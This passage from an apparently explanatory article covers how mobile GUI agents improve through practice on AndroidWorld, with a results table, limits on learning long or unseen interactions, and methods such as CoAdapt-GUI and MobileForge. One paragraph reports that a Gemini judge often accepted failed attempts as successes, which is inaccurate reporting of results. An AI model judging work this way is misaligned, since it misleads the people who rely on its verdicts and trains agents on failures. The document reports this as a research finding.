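| No practice in the new apps | 47.2% | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Practice updates the model only | 53.7% | 25.5% | 40.0% |
| Practice updates the notes only | 63.9% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| Practice updates both | 70.4% | 34.3% | 52.9% |

Updating only the model raised success by 1.4 points overall and lowered it for apps in new categories, though each change amounts to only about two attempts. Training was limited to a small set of added weights and at most 160 attempts per app, so training more weights or using more attempts might work better. The notes helped much more, but they contain a stronger model's judgement as well as the agent's own experience. For apps in familiar categories, the agent also received notes from similar apps.

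On new versions of task templates the agent had practised, updating both reached 45.0%, while Gu and colleagues had reported 37.5% for updating the model alone.

Outside a benchmark, an agent practicing in a new app also needs a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. AndroidWorld has a program that checks this, but most apps don't. Gu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge while training on easy tasks. After 400 training steps, the success rate rose 11.5 points, compared with 26.2 points when AndroidWorld's checks supplied the reward. Gemini often accepted failed attempts, so the agent learned from actions that hadn't worked.

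### What practice cannot reach

An agent can't reinforce an action that it never tries. AppVLM learned to clear a file name with a long press because some of its attempts happened to include one and succeeded. It didn't learn to use the clipboard, because none of its successful attempts used it. Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge that SoLS can't learn an interaction that is missing from both the starting model and its attempts.

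Long tasks have the same problem even when the agent can perform every action in them, because it gets a reward only for completing the whole task. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and never recovers from a mistake would complete AndroidWorld's 60-step map task about once in 560 attempts. The 15,000 attempts used to train SoLS average fewer than 190 per task. Gu and colleagues also stopped every practice attempt after 20 steps to save memory, so their agent could never complete a longer task in training.

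Outside help can produce the first success. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest adding demonstrations of the missing interactions or mixing in attempts by other models. In *CoAdapt-GUI*, every recorded attempt in Chrome failed for the first 11 rounds. In the twelfth, an agent with revised notes solved a maze task in one of four attempts, which provided a success to train on. The agent with the original notes still failed every time.

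*MobileForge* (2026) describes a method that uses corrective hints during practice and trains the model on the results. The method improved several models on AndroidWorld and MobileWorld, but practice was limited to AndroidWorld's apps, and long tasks across several apps remained difficult.
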